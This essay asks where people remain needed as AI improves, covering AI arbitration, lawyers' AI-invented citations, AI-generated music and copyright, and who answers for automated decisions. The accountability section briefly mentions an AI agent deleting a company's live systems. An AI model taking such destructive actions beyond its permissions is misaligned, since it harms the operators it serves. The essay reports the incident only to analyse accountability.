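Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the two sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It was initially limited to two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents, without witnesses. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026).

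The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500, which covers administration and a human arbitrator, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* The other side has ten business days to respond. Both then submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. The parties correct these summaries and comment on a further account of the case's timeline and main issues. Either party can reject the human arbitrator the system proposes. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever she thinks is wrong, and signs and issues the award.

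*AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), says the system saves 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 to 45 per cent of the cost. These figures did not originally come from completed cases. The law firm Faegre Drinker had already attributed similar ones to early testing in February 2026, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the system had issued no awards by March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties and no witnesses. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the system is not yet suited to complex or subjective cases.

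This system has a human in the loop in the strict sense, because no award exists until the arbitrator signs it. How much she adds is less certain. Mondaq notes that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how deeply she must review the submissions. She also sees a finished draft before she has to commit to a decision, although Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision first. If much of the saving comes from needing fewer of her hours, saving more would leave her less time to exercise judgement.

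The parties may well be the better checkers. They know the facts, they have money at stake, and each will read the summary of its own case with great suspicion. But the AAA does not show them the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so they cannot check the part of the work that calls for judgement.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A more immediate problem for courts is lawyers who use AI to prepare arguments and cite cases it has invented. The University of Chicago Law School reports that such filings are increasingly common and that courts have punished some of the lawyers responsible. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and got cases that did not exist, and a colleague signed the filing without checking them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined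 the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Rule 11 of the American federal rules of civil procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing for a client. By signing, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, though she does not guarantee that everything in the filing is true. She also certifies that, as far as she knows, the filing has no improper purpose, the law or a serious argument for changing it supports her legal claims, and her factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation.

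Better AI will make invented citations rarer, and software with access to a legal database can easily catch those that remain. Citations to real cases that do not support the argument are harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case and understand both it and the argument. If a machine became reliably better than lawyers at this too, courts might accept its check as a reasonable inquiry, and they could still punish the lawyer if the check was inadequate.

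### Does a judge have to be a person?

American judges have been wary of going further. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in his work, quoting Senator Chuck Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

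In *Metis AI*, Xiang Li (2026) argues on philosophical grounds for keeping people in such roles. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge gained from experience. Li accepts that machines can gradually acquire one kind, familiarity with a particular system, but thinks another kind exists only in the encounter between people. His main example is a doctor planning cancer treatment with a patient whose family disagrees about it. The patient may work out what they mean by quality of life only during that conversation, so nobody could have written it down for a machine beforehand. A judge might likewise learn what a dispute is really about only by questioning the parties.

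Li also argues that taking personal responsibility is part of what makes something a judgement. He thinks a diagnosis signed by a doctor is a different social act from an identically worded one produced by an algorithm. On this view, a machine can produce the text of a judge's reasons but cannot take responsibility for them. More data would not help, because the parties to these decisions often have all the facts and disagree about what they mean. Li calls such tasks resistant to larger models and better designs because the difficulty comes from human social life, not from computing.

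His argument about conversation is weaker. A language model can generate questions for people too, and revise its conclusions based on their answers. Many legal decisions also involve no conversation. The AAA's arbitration is based on documents, and a human arbitrator in such a case does not meet the parties either. When the two sides disagree about meaning, the case usually ends because they and everybody else accept the court's authority to decide it, not because the two sides reach a shared understanding, and the loser often remains unconvinced.

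The argument about responsibility is harder to answer, because a machine cannot lose its job or its reputation. But, as Li stresses, the argument depends on how people have arranged their institutions. He writes that a task may be trivially easy for a computer and still require a named person because law or professional practice demands one. If so, more capable machines would not remove the need for a person, but a change in the law could, or an agreement between the parties where the law permits one.

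Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) built Arbitrus, a system meant to decide private disputes by itself. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, they claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators, that it cuts the cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, and that American arbitration law permits it. They have an obvious interest in selling the system, but the lower price matters. A builder who is owed $30,000 would be foolish to spend $100,000 to recover it, so without a machine he may get no decision at all. If he and his customer both understand what they are agreeing to, it is hard to see why they should have to pay for a human judge just because other people value one.

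But the consent has to be real. Two construction firms with lawyers can protect their own interests, but a customer who clicks through a phone company's terms has hardly chosen anything. The company that wrote those terms could also choose the model, and Rizner's results show how much that choice might matter. The AAA requires both sides to opt in, but they can do so in a contract signed long before any dispute.

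An appeal would provide some protection and let people concentrate on the cases where somebody thinks the machine was wrong. The losing side also has a much stronger motive to find the machine's mistakes than a reviewer who reads every file. But American courts normally overturn an arbitrator's award only for problems such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, not for mistakes of law or fact alone. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) warns that a losing party could attack an award made with AI by claiming that the arbitrator exceeded her powers. Parties who wanted a person to reconsider the merits would generally have to arrange a private appeal in advance, and pay for it.

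Some authorities want to rule out full automation regardless of what the parties agree to. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce has advised arbitrators since 2024 not to delegate decisions to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported that California had moved closer to becoming the first American state to forbid arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

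Consent cannot justify a machine judge in a criminal court, because the defendant has not agreed to be there. The state brings him before the court and may lock him up, so its authority has to be acceptable to people who would never have chosen it. European law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machines. In private disputes, the parties can show how much they value a human judge through the contracts they sign. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wonders whether companies will start requiring a human arbitrator in theirs. If they do so when a machine is just as accurate and costs a tenth as much, they will be paying for something other than accuracy.

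## Does music need people once machines can make it?

Accuracy matters much less in music than in law or driving. A wrong verdict may send someone to prison, but a listener who dislikes a song can skip it. There is also no agreed answer to check a song against. An employer can count the errors a reviewer catches in code, but two people who disagree about a chorus may each be right about what they enjoy. If people keep a place in music, it will be because they have better taste than machines, because a song means more to listeners when a person made it, or because the law gives rights only to human authors.

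### From prompt to release

Suno and Udio turn a written description into a finished recording with instruments and, if the user wants, lyrics and vocals. Suppose a woman wants to release a country song about her late father's truck. She describes the style and mood, and either writes the lyrics herself or lets the software write them. The description can be as short as "a joyful, bouncy, animated trance song", one of the prompts Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*. Suno returned two recordings for each prompt.

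The woman listens to both recordings and keeps one or asks for more. Udio warns its users that the same text describes an infinite number of possible tracks, so no wording will reliably produce the song in her head. If she likes most of a recording, she can cut the ending, replace the synthetic voice with her own, or have the software redo a verse. She then chooses a title, an artist's name and a cover picture, and sends everything to a distributor, which delivers recordings to streaming services. She also has to get people to listen, which may take longer than the rest.

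She can make a choice at every step, but software could make nearly all of those choices. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Breaking Rust, an act with AI-made instruments, vocals and image, reached number one on an American chart of country song downloads in November 2025. Few people still buy downloads, so that chart is easier to top than most. The Velvet Sundown, which had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, called itself a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", but listeners could not tell how much direction people had given.

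Software could also choose between versions of a song by predicting which one people would skip least. It would have more trouble replacing the woman in judging whether the song suits her father, because she is the only authority on that. A café owner who wants four hours of background guitar music would probably be happy to let the software make every choice.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

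In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was entirely AI-generated. Two of the tracks were, and 97 per cent of participants failed the test, according to Deezer (2025), the French streaming service that paid for the survey.

That figure comes from only three tracks, so it cannot establish how well people recognise AI music in general. If failing meant getting at least one track wrong, somebody who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. The listeners did worse than that, so something must have drawn them towards wrong answers, possibly the choice of tracks. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

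Smaller experiments also found that people are often, though not always, bad at telling AI music from human music. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, gave a human producer and Suno the same instructions for a calm track and an upbeat one. Of the listeners asked to tell them apart, 56.9 per cent labelled the upbeat pair correctly, but only 13.7 per cent did so for the calm pair, and most thought Suno's calm track was the human one. Musical training may not help much. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, tested 71 trained listeners and found only a very small association between who composed a melody and who the listeners thought had composed it.

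### The same music under two labels

Even people who can't tell AI music from human music may care which one they are hearing. Researchers can test this by playing everyone the same recording, telling some listeners that a person composed it and others that AI did, and comparing their ratings. Any difference must then come from what the listeners believe.

In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight short piano pieces to 300 Americans. Four were by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and four were AI-generated counterparts. Each piece was labelled "human" or "AI", often falsely. Listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the pieces labelled human and 50 per cent of those labelled AI. Whether a person or AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference. Listeners also rated their stories as slightly less engaging under the AI label (3.23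 against 3.42 on a six-point scale), a very small effect of about 0.17 of the spread between listeners.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found a larger effect. They gave one group of listeners the right labels and swapped the labels for another. Suno's calm track was the favourite of 72 per cent of listeners who were told a person had composed it, but of only 41 per cent of those who were told it was AI-made. For the upbeat pair, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent. Swapping the labels also put an "AI" label on the producer's track, so these gaps combine the effects of changing both labels. The labels had no significant influence on which track people thought served its purpose better. Overall, 58.9 per cent of those answers favoured the producer's music, which came from Myndstream, the wellness-music company where Ray Chaudhuri works.

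Stammer and colleagues played 76 AI-generated tracks to 178 people. Listeners who thought they were hearing film soundtracks rated how much they liked them at 3.18 out of 5 on average, while those who knew the music came from AI rated it 2.88. After the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The label may still have had an effect, since the data were compatible with a gap as large as 0.43. The choice of generator mattered more. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 higher than those from a rival program, Stable Audio, which suggests that better software could outweigh the label.

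In *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), 400 British and American listeners heard songs in Norwegian, a language they did not speak. Each song came with a description of the human musician or AI model that had supposedly created it. Ratings did not differ significantly between songs attributed to people and songs attributed to AI, although the average for AI was a little lower. Descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a musician abusing young assistants, lowered liking by about eight points out of 100, and the effect was similar when the supposed culprit was an AI model. Listeners seem to respond to the story behind a song even when it is not about a person.

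These differences between experiments fit a pattern found in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026), a review of 18 studies of listeners. An AI label did the most harm to responses to classical music and piano performances. It did little or no harm to responses to electronic music and pop, and in one pop study it even raised listeners' positive emotions. Perhaps people expect a pianist to have feelings and a dance track to come from a machine. Nearly all of this research used short clips that people heard once or twice, so it cannot show whether anyone would grow attached to an AI song over years, as people do to songs from their teens.

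### Songs that hardly anybody plays

AI now produces a large share of new recordings, but these attract very little of the listening. VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions* reports that entirely AI-generated tracks made up 18 per cent of daily uploads to Deezer in June 2025 and 44 per cent, or nearly 75,000 tracks a day, by April 2026. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that their share passed half for the first time in July.

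In April, AI tracks received only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 85 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent. Across its whole catalogue, 8 per cent of streams were fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). If the 85 per cent figure is right, genuine streams of AI tracks made up less than half of one per cent of all streams.

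The fraud works because streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to how often each track is played. A fraudster uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them, which takes money from everyone else paid from the pool. Spreading the plays over many songs makes the pattern harder to notice, and AI supplies the songs almost free. Much of this music has no human musician or audience. VICE describes the case of Michael Smith, who used bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to take more than $8 million from streaming services.

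Low listening figures do not prove that people dislike AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, where many people find new songs, and most new human recordings probably get few plays too. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when the industry worries about AI uploads. Its listening figures cover only its own service and only the tracks it classes as entirely AI-generated.

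### Who owns the song?

American copyright law protects only works that have a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged that rule with a picture his program, the Creativity Machine, had produced by itself. The Copyright Office rejected his claim, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

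The Supreme Court sets no precedent by declining a case, so the law firm Knobbe Martens overstates the effect when it writes in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the refusal essentially applies the human authorship principle nationwide. The Court could still take up the question later, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes. The case also left open the more practical question of how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had given up any argument that he himself was the author.

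The U.S. Copyright Office had already addressed this question in a January 2025 report. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), states that AI output can be protected only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". Artists can use AI as a tool without losing copyright, but writing prompts alone does not qualify them for it.

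The Office reasons that a prompt conveys an idea, which copyright does not protect, while the software determines how that idea is expressed. To illustrate this, it asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The software supplied the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand to hold the paper. In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times only produces more chance results, and picking the best one is not authorship. The effort involved doesn't count either, because copyright protects original expression.

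Applied to the song about the truck, the Office's approach would probably give these results.

| What the woman does | What she could own |
|---|---|
| Writes prompts and picks the best version | Nothing in the recording |
| Writes the lyrics | The lyrics |
| Supplies a melody she composed | The melody, where listeners can still recognise it |
| Sings over the generated backing | Her own performance |
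| Creatively rearranges generated sections | The arrangement, but not the sections themselves |

Courts may draw the line elsewhere. The artist Jason Allen sued the Copyright Office in 2024 over an image he had refined through hundreds of prompts. His suit raises the question that Thaler's case left open. In China, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man owned the copyright in an AI-generated image after he used more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments. The Copyright Office accepts that its answer on prompts could change if software gave users much closer control over the result.

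The American rule gives people a financial reason to stay involved. If the woman only writes prompts, anybody may copy the recording or use it in an advertisement without paying her. If she writes the lyrics, even in an afternoon, others need her permission to use them. Knobbe Martens advises people who want copyright to document their creative contributions thoroughly.

That incentive is strong for a film studio commissioning a theme tune, because the studio could lose a lot of money if rivals were free to copy the tune. A company that generates thousands of tracks for sleep playlists has much less reason to pay a songwriter, because it earns little from each track and can easily replace any that others copy. The rule is also easy to evade, because the woman could claim that she wrote lyrics that came from a chatbot. A song can also go on sale without the human signature that an arbitrator's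 award needs.

### Licences and labels

Musicians may also earn money from AI music they had no part in making. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for training their software on copyrighted recordings without permission. In late 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both firms. The companies announced plans to develop licensed services, and said artists could choose whether to let users generate music with their voices. Udio agreed to keep the songs people made inside its own service, while Suno said it would limit downloads to paying customers.

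Such deals can pay a singer for her old recordings and her permission without requiring any new work from her. But they do address an objection that many listeners share. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 73 per cent thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material to generate new music without the original artist's clear approval.

Listeners who cannot hear the difference between human and AI-generated music can choose human music only if somebody tells them which it is. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 80 per cent of people want labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of generators to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, but listeners learn nothing from the mark unless a streaming service displays it.

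Spotify, Tidal and YouTube Music all accept entirely AI-generated tracks, and each has its own ways of limiting spam (Leong, *AI‑Generated Music Surges to 44% of New Uploads on Deezer*). Deezer has gone further by tagging more than 14 million albums, and by the end of 2026 it plans to give users a switch that excludes AI music from their searches (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Labelling is hardest for tracks that combine human and AI work. An "AI" tag would barely distinguish a singer who cleaned up her recording with software from somebody who typed one sentence, though the Copyright Office would treat them very differently.

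### How much of the market wants a person?

One view is that listeners will keep paying for human music however good the machines become. A better generator cannot satisfy somebody who wants a song by a person, just as a perfect copy does not satisfy a collector who wants the original painting. Many people say they feel this way. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54 per cent of respondents called it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. This resistance does not clearly fade as people become more familiar with AI. Use of AI grew across the eight countries surveyed, but the share of Americans who saw it as a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 per cent.

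The other view, which fits people's behaviour better, is that this preference covers only part of the market. Of the streaming users surveyed in 2026, 74 per cent thought their playlists contained no entirely AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one such track. These were different groups of people, and a single track in a large collection was enough to count. Still, many listeners evidently have AI music without knowing it. One study in He and Sun's review found that people's resistance weakened once they had listened to AI songs, although some remained reluctant to support them.

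Background music seems the easiest kind to automate. Some participants in the experiment by Stammer and colleagues thought AI music would be fine for studying or relaxing, and Suno did best against the human producer on calm instrumental music. People who play music to help them sleep seldom look up the composer. The shops and apps that choose such music care about its price, and a generator can supply it very cheaply.

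Star singers and live performers are in a stronger position, because their audiences pay partly to be near a particular person. Even *ABBA Voyage*, a London concert in which digital figures replace the band's members, sells tickets because the members are famous, and it employs live musicians. But none of the label experiments described here tested what people would pay for a concert, so the case for live music rests more on common sense than on measurement.

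Most professional musicians play on other people's records, write for advertisements and games, or mix and master recordings. In the 2026 survey, 45 per cent of people found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. If fans care mainly about who wrote and sang the song, their preference could keep the singer in work without protecting the drummer or the sound engineer.

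The second view is stronger on present evidence. The preference for human music is real, but it is often small, varies with the kind of music, and has little effect when tracks are unlabeled. Deezer's switch should provide better evidence than a survey, because it will show how many people exclude AI music when it takes one click. It will not show how many would pay more for music made by people, since the subscription will cost the same either way.

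## Must a person answer for what a machine decides?

When a bank refuses a loan or a car injures somebody, the person affected usually wants someone to answer for it. Many people think this demand will keep humans in automated work of this kind however good the machines become. They often quote two lines from an old IBM training slide, "A computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

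Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making* on IBM's website, attributes the lines to a 1979 training manual, but nobody can confirm this. Willison recounts in *A computer can never be held accountable* that a picture of the page seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, after somebody found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy.

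The argument needs two premises that are not on the slide. In full, it might run:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Somebody must be accountable for every management decision.
3. Only the party that makes a decision can be accountable for it.
4. So a computer must never make a management decision.

The first premise is true at present. A computer has no savings to pay damages from and no career to lose, and switching it off punishes nobody except perhaps its owner. The second premise is reasonable, but the third is false. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks somebody down at work, his employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained him well. Government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met, and the bank's directors already answer for thousands of refusal letters they have not read. Without the third premise, it follows only that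 somebody must answer for what the computer decides, and that can be a company that does not take part in each decision.

A defender of the slide could reply that the delivery driver is accountable too, and takes care because he may lose his job, whereas a machine has nothing to fear. This is a real difference, but fear is only one way to get careful work. A company can test, correct or replace its software if it has a reason to. The pressure therefore needs to fall on whoever can change the machine, and the clerk who signs its letters usually can't.

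### Can responsibility disappear?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it. With an ordinary machine, the operator is at fault if she ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is at fault if the machine doesn't work as the manual describes. But a machine that goes on learning while in use follows rules that nobody wrote. Because its maker can't predict those rules and its operator can't control them, Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

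Matthias's argument works better for single decisions than for the choice to use the machine at all. Suppose tests show that the bank's software wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred. The directors cannot know which applicants these will be, but they know that if 10,000 people apply, about 100 will be refused a loan they should have had. They accepted that result when they bought the software, and applicants can fairly ask them to defend it.

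A gap in responsibility remains when everyone involved took proper care and a machine still fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. The same can happen with a bridge that collapses because of a weakness unknown to the engineers of its day. Nobody deserves blame in such cases, but a court can still decide who pays for the damage.

More often, there are too many people to blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, complain that when an AI agent does something disastrous, such as deleting a company's live systems, people explain it by saying that the agent acted autonomously. But somebody gave the agent permission to delete things, somebody else trained it, and a third person approved its use. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The usual remedy is to settle in advance which of these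 people or companies will answer for what the agent does.

Philosophers have also tried to specify what kind of control people need. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for unlawful killings. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

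The bank's software would meet the tracking condition if its treatment of the man who had nursed his parent matched what the directors would want, and changed if they found good reason to change their policy. It would meet the tracing condition if somebody at the bank or its supplier understood the software's abilities and limits and was in a position to answer for it. Neither condition requires a clerk to approve each letter, and a clerk who approved every letter without reading it would not help meet either one. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly warn in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person in or on the loop may lack the understanding, speed or attention to intervene.

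General AI would probably make tracking easier, because a system that understood people's reasons could respond to more of them. It might make tracing harder, because fewer people would understand the system. How much harder depends on what they need to understand. A hospital director can answer for her surgeons without being able to operate, because she knows how reliable they are and what they should not attempt. If this kind of knowledge is enough, a person could answer for a machine far more capable than herself.

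Wood and Rebera also want people involved because people respond to situations in ways nobody can write down as rules, but machines already learn many abilities without written rules. Their claim that machines cannot be morally responsible is harder to dispute. It supports having a responsible person somewhere, which is all the tracing condition requires.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Putting a person in the loop can make accountability worse if she takes the blame for things she could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility to somebody who had limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human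 operator", according to a summary of her work from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows why such cases are hard to judge. Uber was testing its automated driving system in a Volvo, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. At about 10 p.m., the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

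According to the NTSB report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and had left such emergencies to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

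Investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention, although it had the means to.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a messaging program Uber's staff used for work.

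Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done little to prevent. A company that gives someone a job people are known to do badly shares the fault when that person does it badly. The criminal courts dealt only with the crash itself, but the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called it "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports.

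FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that Uber settled with the family soon after the crash. The company paid compensation, but the punishment fell on its employee, Vasquez. Without being prosecuted, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, monitored operators' attention and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Publicity and investigators evidently put pressure on the company, which had the power to make its cars safer. Vasquez's conviction may have made other operators more careful, but it could not have restored the emergency braking.

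### Doctors who sign for an insurer

Vasquez took the blame for failing to act. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, raises the separate question of whether the doctors who signed its decisions really made them.

The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to older Americans. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with similar ones in a database of about six million.

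Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the program replaced doctors. They say managers told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. They also say staff refused to give patients the program's reports because the information was proprietary. No court has yet ruled on whether any of this is true.

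The insurer UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors can refuse cover on medical grounds. About 122 of these doctors work for naviHealth, and the insurer says they judge each patient individually and do not rely on the nH Predict program. Some 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to next review whether the patient still needs to stay.

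Both accounts could be largely true. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, the doctors were reviewing recommendations from case managers who had to meet the 1 per cent target. If so, a doctor would tend to receive a patient's file around the date the program had predicted he would leave, with a recommendation to stop paying. She might think carefully about every file and still end most stays when the program predicted. To find out who was deciding, we would need to know how often the doctors departed from the predictions and what happened to staff who did.

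In this case, the patients' right to a human decision depends on the wording of their insurer's documents. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare had told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions. If UnitedHealthcare changed that wording, future customers could not bring these two claims.

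In March 2026 the same court, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, ordered the company to produce documents about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and about how it rewarded and disciplined the people who recommended care. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left for later whether the program decided who got cover. The two sides were still preparing their evidence in September, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses.

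The complaint's best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate, is the share of appealed refusals that patients allegedly got reversed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate across all refusals may be lower. The claim that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal comes from a study of a different kind of insurance plan.

Better figures come from a report by the US health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals of admission to a skilled nursing facility. Insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals, and 97 per cent of those made by naviHealth. Overall, insurers reversed about 17 of every 100 refusals, and 82 stood because nobody appealed.

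UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests by May 2023, so these figures do not measure the program's accuracy. If the company is right, naviHealth's staff made those refusals without the program, and having a human decide did little to protect the patients.

### Laws that require a person

European law addresses this kind of problem most directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result, so a human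 often gets involved only after the machine has decided, and only if the person asks.

The word "solely" seems to give companies an easy loophole, because a bank could have a clerk sign every letter and claim that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice made that loophole harder to use in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank had then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions.

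The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no recourse, because Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The case involved a score from an outside company, but the court's reasoning could also apply to any bank whose clerk signs whatever the software recommends. Under that reasoning, it matters how closely people's decisions follow the machine's output, which is also what the Minnesota patients want evidence of.

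Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that judges whether individuals are creditworthy, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In general, the Act does not require anybody to approve each decision, so a person on the loop may be enough. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

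These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to delay. Under the law the EU adopted in 2026, the duties for systems on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, their effect will depend largely on whether companies give overseers more than a warning about automation bias, since people miss many errors even when they know a system can fail.

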